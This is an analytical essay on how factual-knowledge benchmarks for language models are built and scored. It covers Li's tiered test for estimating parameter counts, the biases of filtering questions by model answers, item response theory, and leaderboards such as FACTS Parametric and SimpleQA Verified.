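Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, set out to estimate how many parameters closed models have. A model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as the year a town was founded, so it has to store the fact, and storing more facts takes more parameters. Li therefore built a test of 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Tier 1 includes the capital of Norway, tier 5 the founding year of Eliot, Maine, and tier 7 the country in which Tadekho Hill lies (Canada).

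GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, and about four fifths of these are in the two easiest tiers, because a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't learned. Most of the harder questions come from Wikidata and databases of computer-science researchers.

Li assigned the tiers with six reference models, ordered from the weakest, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, to the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. Tier 7 holds the questions that all six missed. Li dropped the roughly 15% of candidate questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one missed. A later check removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, leaving 1,311.

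The overall score is the unweighted average of a model's accuracy in the seven tiers. Wrong answers and refusals both score zero. On questions about researchers, an answer that gets only the field right scores half a point. The results are from mid-2026 and cover four recent models and one older, smaller model.

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
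| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% | 95% | 67% | 20% | 82.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 94% | 91% | 60% | 20% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, thinking | 100% | 99% | 97% | 96% | 84% | 46% | 18% | 77.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99% | 100% | 94% | 81% | 41% | 13% | 5% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 97% | 96% | 51% | 26% | 3% | 1% | 1% | 39.2% |

Li compared the average score with the number of parameters for 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The score rises by 15.9 points with each tenfold increase in parameters, and a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the parameter count explains 91% of the variance in scores.

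To explain this line, Li proposes that accuracy within a tier follows a logistic curve:

accuracy in tier i = L_i / (1 + exp(−k_i × (log N − m_i)))

where N is the number of parameters, L_i the highest accuracy the tier allows, k_i the steepness, and m_i the value of log N at which accuracy reaches half of L_i. Unlike a recall curve, this one describes models of different size on facts of similar obscurity. Harder tiers have their midpoints at larger sizes, and the average of seven such staggered curves is close to a straight line. However, Li's reported fits for the separate tiers are straight lines too, so the S shape within a tier remains a theoretical proposal.

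The R² of 0.91 is high partly because the models vary so widely in size. For a single model, Li's 90% prediction interval runs from about a third to about three times the estimated size. Among mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, R² is 0.67.

A good fit to model size also doesn't show that the tiers correspond to fact frequency. For 78 of the Wikidata questions, the correlation between page views and the share of models that answered correctly was 0.77. For the questions about researchers, the rank correlation with citations was 0.58. Li also compared questions about an entity's name with questions about its founding year. For the most prominent entities, models correctly answered 73% of the name questions and 47% of the year questions, compared with 30% and 26% for the most obscure. Texts about a famous bridge nearly always name it but seldom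 say when it opened, so fame helps models learn its name more than its opening year. The tiers therefore group facts by difficulty, which depends only partly on frequency.

### Refusals and penalties

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 61.9%, lower than the older Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.5%. Li attributes the drop largely to refusals. The clearest case is in tier 5, where Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. We can't tell from a score without penalties whether a model lacks a fact or knows it and declines to answer.

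Deducting points for wrong answers favours cautious models. Without a deduction, Li's method gives an estimate of 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1 and 0.5 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7. With a deduction of two points per wrong answer, the estimates are 1.3 and 1.5 trillion, so the order reverses even though neither model's answers have changed.

The first version of the test did deduct points. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the test's code for *Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) and found that it raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper introducing the test said otherwise. They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li then dropped the deduction and removed faulty questions, and now puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion, with a 90%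 interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The size estimates are very uncertain, but Sturb and LawrenceC still consider the approach promising.

### Equal tiers are a chosen mix

Giving each tier 200 questions is as much a choice about the test's mix of well-known and obscure facts as any other allocation. Li's straight-line fits show how much that mix matters. In these fits, each tenfold increase in parameters adds the following number of points in each tier.

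| Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 14.4 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 22.4 | 7.7 | 2.2 |

The average of these numbers is 15.9, the gain Li reports for the whole test. With the same models and answers, a test made only of tiers 3 to 5 would show a gain of 26.5 points, and one made only of tiers 1, 2 and 7 would show a gain of 7.9.

The mix also affects the level of the score. In a natural collection of facts, the hardest tiers would probably be by far the largest because of the long tail of rare facts. GPT-5.5's score would then be much closer to its 20% in tier 7 than to its published average of 82.6%.

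The mix can also affect which of two models ranks first. Claude Opus 4.7 with thinking averages 69.8% and Grok-4.20, a model from xAI, averages 69.3%.

| Questions | Claude Opus 4.7, thinking | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 96.5% | 83.5% |
| Tiers 5 to 7 | 32.3% | 40.3% |

Grok's 8-point lead on the harder tiers is about three times its standard error. This pair stands out among many possible pairs, so luck probably played some part, and Grok may also gain by guessing on questions that Claude declines to answer. Still, a test with more questions from tiers 3 and 4 would put Claude clearly ahead, and one with more from tiers 5 to 7 would put Grok ahead.

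Equal tiers have the advantage of being fixed. A researcher could run the same reference models on a second test, sort its questions into tiers by the same rule, and weight the tiers equally. The tiers would then replace WASB's frequency buckets, and the researcher wouldn't need the training text. The method would work only while all the reference models remained available, and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is a commercial product that its developer could withdraw.

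### What filtering by model answers does

Sorting questions into tiers by models' answers distorts those models' scores. Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, the weakest reference model, scores 94% in tier 1 and 15% in tier 2. SmolLM2, an open model with 0.36 billion parameters, scores 82% and 54% in the same tiers. Qwen's drop is larger because its own answers determined the boundary between the two tiers.

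The same thing happens in the top tiers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 94% in tier 6 and 11% in tier 7, compared with 80% and 24% for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. Tier 7 was meant to contain only questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro missed. The model presumably scores above zero there because answers and grades vary between runs. Li leaves the Gemini 3 models out of the size estimates for this reason.

Many test writers use a simpler filter and discard every question that some existing model answers correctly. This changes the mix of facts. Suppose half of the candidate questions concern frequent facts and half concern rare ones, and the model correctly answers 80% of the questions about frequent facts and 20% of those about rare ones. Only 20% of the remaining questions will concern frequent facts.

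Suppose a second model also scores 80% on frequent facts and 20% on rare ones. Both models then score 50% on the unfiltered questions. If their knowledge overlaps only as much as chance predicts, the second model scores 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32% on the filtered test. If it knows exactly the same facts as the filtering model, it scores zero. A score on a filtered test therefore depends partly on how much a model's knowledge differs from the filtering model's. A model trained on text similar to the filtering model's will look weaker than an equally knowledgeable one trained on different text.

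Filtering also violates the equal-difficulty assumption. The frequent facts that remain are those the filtering model failed to learn even though they appeared often in its training data, so they are probably harder for other models than frequent facts usually are. We therefore can't expect a model to have the same accuracy on filtered and unfiltered tests, even for facts of the same frequency.

Li drops questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one missed, treating such results as a sign that the question is ambiguous. Some of these questions surely are ambiguous, but the same result would occur if the weaker model's training text covered the fact better. Dropping these questions also makes models look more alike in which questions they miss than they really are.

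### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory replaces the handful of tiers with a separate difficulty for every question. Psychologists developed it for examinations, in which different candidates often sit different papers. Its simplest version, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, describe, has one parameter per question:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

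where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If we rearrange the formula, ability minus difficulty equals the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, ln(P / (1 − P)).

This makes it possible to compare models that answered different questions. Suppose model A correctly answers 73 of 100 questions on an easy test and model B correctly answers 50 of 100 on a hard one, so A has the higher raw accuracy. A third model, C, scored 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. For simplicity, assume that all the questions within a test are equally difficult.

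1. The scale has no natural zero, so set C's ability to 0.
2. C's log odds are ln(73/27) = 1 on the easy test and ln(27/73) = −1 on the hard one. The difficulties are therefore −1 and 1.
3. Model A's log odds on the easy test are also 1, so its ability is −1 + 1 = 0.
4. Model B's log odds on the hard test are ln(50/50) = 0, so its ability is 1 + 0 = 1.

Model B is more able than Model A. The formula predicts that B would score 88% on the easy test, where A scored 73%. Their abilities differ by 1, with a standard error of about 0.3, not counting any error in the difficulties. Model C's results on both tests replace the frequency counts used in WASB and α_m.

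The two-parameter version adds a discrimination, a, for each question:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A question's discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. If a model's ability is one unit above the question's difficulty, the chance is 88% when a is 2 and 62% when a is 0.5. If its ability is one unit below, the chance is 12% when a is 2 and 38% when a is 0.5. Questions with low discrimination are little help in determining which model is better, often because the listed answer is wrong.

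Once a and b are known for every question, a researcher can fit a new model's ability θ by maximum likelihood, as Christoph and colleagues fit α_m. If u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is the sum of a × (u − P) over all questions. At the maximum this slope is zero, so

Σ a × u = Σ a × P(correct)

The best estimate is therefore the ability at which the model's expected score equals its actual score, with each question weighted by its discrimination. A longer version of the formula adds a floor for guessing and a ceiling for faulty questions, like the g and k of the psychometric curve described earlier.

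### What Fluid Benchmarking found

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested the two-parameter version on language models. They estimated a and b for each question in six benchmarks, including MMLU, from the answers of 102 models on a public leaderboard. They then scored six other models, each at 61 to 94 checkpoints during its training.

The method also chooses the questions one at a time. After each answer, it updates the estimate of θ and selects the remaining question with the largest Fisher information, a² × P × (1 − P). This value is highest when the question's difficulty matches the current ability estimate, so weaker models get easier questions.

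The researchers measured two properties of the scores. The first is the gap between a model's rank as predicted from one benchmark and its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. The second is how much the score fluctuates from one point in training to the next. Lower is better for both, and the results below are for 100 questions per benchmark.

| Method | Error in predicted rank | Fluctuation during training |
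|---|---|---|
| Random questions, raw accuracy | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Random questions, estimated ability | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| Chosen questions, estimated ability | 8.7 | 6.1 |

Replacing accuracy with ability accounts for most of the improvement in predicted rank, while the scores are steadier mostly because the questions are chosen. The method also avoids faulty questions, which tend to have low discrimination. On average, a random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions, and a chosen set contained 0.01.

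These results support the central claim of item response theory, since models at different levels answered different questions and still received scores that predicted their ranks well. But each ability estimate used questions from only one benchmark. Hofmann and colleagues also tried a single ability scale for all six benchmarks, which worked less well than separate scales. A researcher would need a shared scale to compare a model tested on BEAR with one tested on PopQA. Factual tests may fit one scale better than these six benchmarks, which range from arithmetic to common sense, but Hofmann and colleagues didn't test that.

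### When difficulty depends on the model

Each question's difficulty has to be estimated from other models' answers, and those models may be too weak. If none of them answers a question correctly, its difficulty is known only to be high. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all such questions effectively get the same maximum difficulty. A new model that beats all the earlier ones quickly reaches these questions, and the scale doesn't separate them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the estimates regularly with newer models. The facts that few models get right are often the rare ones, so this problem affects the part of a factual test that matters most for frontier models.

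Difficulty estimates can also vary with the questions used to fit them. Zhou and colleagues fitted a neural-network version of item response theory to 12 models' answers on 11 benchmarks, including Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. When they refitted it on random subsets of the questions, the new difficulty estimates correlated with the original ones at between 0.74 and 0.95. The estimates are fairly stable overall, but at a correlation of 0.74, those for single questions could still have sizeable errors.

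A deeper problem is that the same question can be easy for one model and hard for another. Suppose the hard test in the worked example concerns Chinese universities, and model B's training text covers them far better than model C's does. If the questions' difficulty is 0 for B instead of 1, B's score of 50% implies an ability of 0, the same as A's. The calculation still gives 1 because it uses the difficulty estimated from C. Gaber and colleagues' results suggest that such cases are common across languages, since their models gained little from training text that stated a fact in a different language from the question.

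Both formulas assume that the more able of two models is more likely to answer any given question correctly. If this were true, changing the mix of questions could reverse a ranking only by chance. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok-4.20 don't fit this pattern. Claude would rank higher if ability were estimated from tiers 3 and 4, but Grok would rank higher if it were estimated from tiers 5 to 7. A single ability estimate doesn't show such differences, and its value depends on which questions the researcher used, much as α_m does when the fitted curve has the wrong shape.

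In principle, counting how often a fact appears in each model's own training text better accounts for facts that are common for one model and rare for another. Only a developer who has the training text can make this correction.

### How current leaderboards choose questions

FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of a set of factual tests from Google, has 2,104 questions. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe in *The FACTS Leaderboard* how they started with questions that reflect the interests of many users. These mostly concern popular topics, so the team selected the questions on the least frequent topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a search tool, drafted an answer to each question, and the team kept only questions whose answers had support in Wikipedia. They then discarded every question that any of five open models answered correctly without searching, and three people checked each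 remaining question. One question in the test is who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*.

The resulting mix matches neither users' questions nor Wikipedia's facts, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model would get 60% of either right. Cheng and colleagues used open models for the filter to avoid favouring any commercial model on the leaderboard. But a commercial model whose knowledge resembles that of the five open models would still score lower than an equally knowledgeable model with different gaps.

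These scores are from December 2025.

| Model | Accuracy | Declined to answer | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 64.5% |
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5% | 3.8% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 14.0% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 49.6% |

OpenAI's o3 is more accurate than GPT-5 over all questions, but GPT-5 is more accurate when only answered questions are counted. The figures in the last column are hard to compare because each model declined different questions and was therefore scored on a different set of facts. GPT-5 mini answered only a third of the questions, presumably those about the facts most familiar to it, so its 49.6% was probably measured on an easier mix than Gemini 3 Pro's 77.6%.

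The tiers in Li's test give a rough idea of how obscure the FACTS questions are. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus all have FACTS Parametric scores between their tier 5 and tier 6 scores, and closer to tier 6. GPT-4.1, for instance, scores 82% in tier 5, 47% in tier 6 and 51.5% on FACTS. The similarity to tier 6 makes sense, since tier 6 contains questions that a large open model missed and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered, and FACTS contains questions that five open models missed.

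Cheng and colleagues show how the public questions divide by topic and type of answer, but they report each model's accuracy only for the whole test, not by the popularity of the facts. An outsider could produce a rough breakdown by popularity for the public half, because every question comes with a Wikipedia page whose views are on record. Outsiders can't do the same for the private half. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the data-science platform Kaggle holds those questions and tests the models on them, so Kaggle would have to publish that breakdown.

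SimpleQA Verified contains 1,000 questions from OpenAI's earlier SimpleQA test. Its makers removed duplicates, corrected wrong answers and balanced the topics. Balancing topics doesn't control for popularity, since sports questions can be about Olympic champions or third-division goalkeepers. When SimpleQA Verified was released, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1 score, 55.6, ahead of GPT-5. F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy on the questions attempted.

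Scores on SimpleQA Verified depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. According to Epoch AI's page on the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions when given no further instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI added an instruction not to abstain, chosen from nine candidates in trials on 12 models, and retired the scores it had measured without it. Its older scores are therefore not comparable with its newer ones. Epoch AI also suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct's training data included the test's questions, which would make those facts more frequent for that model than for others.
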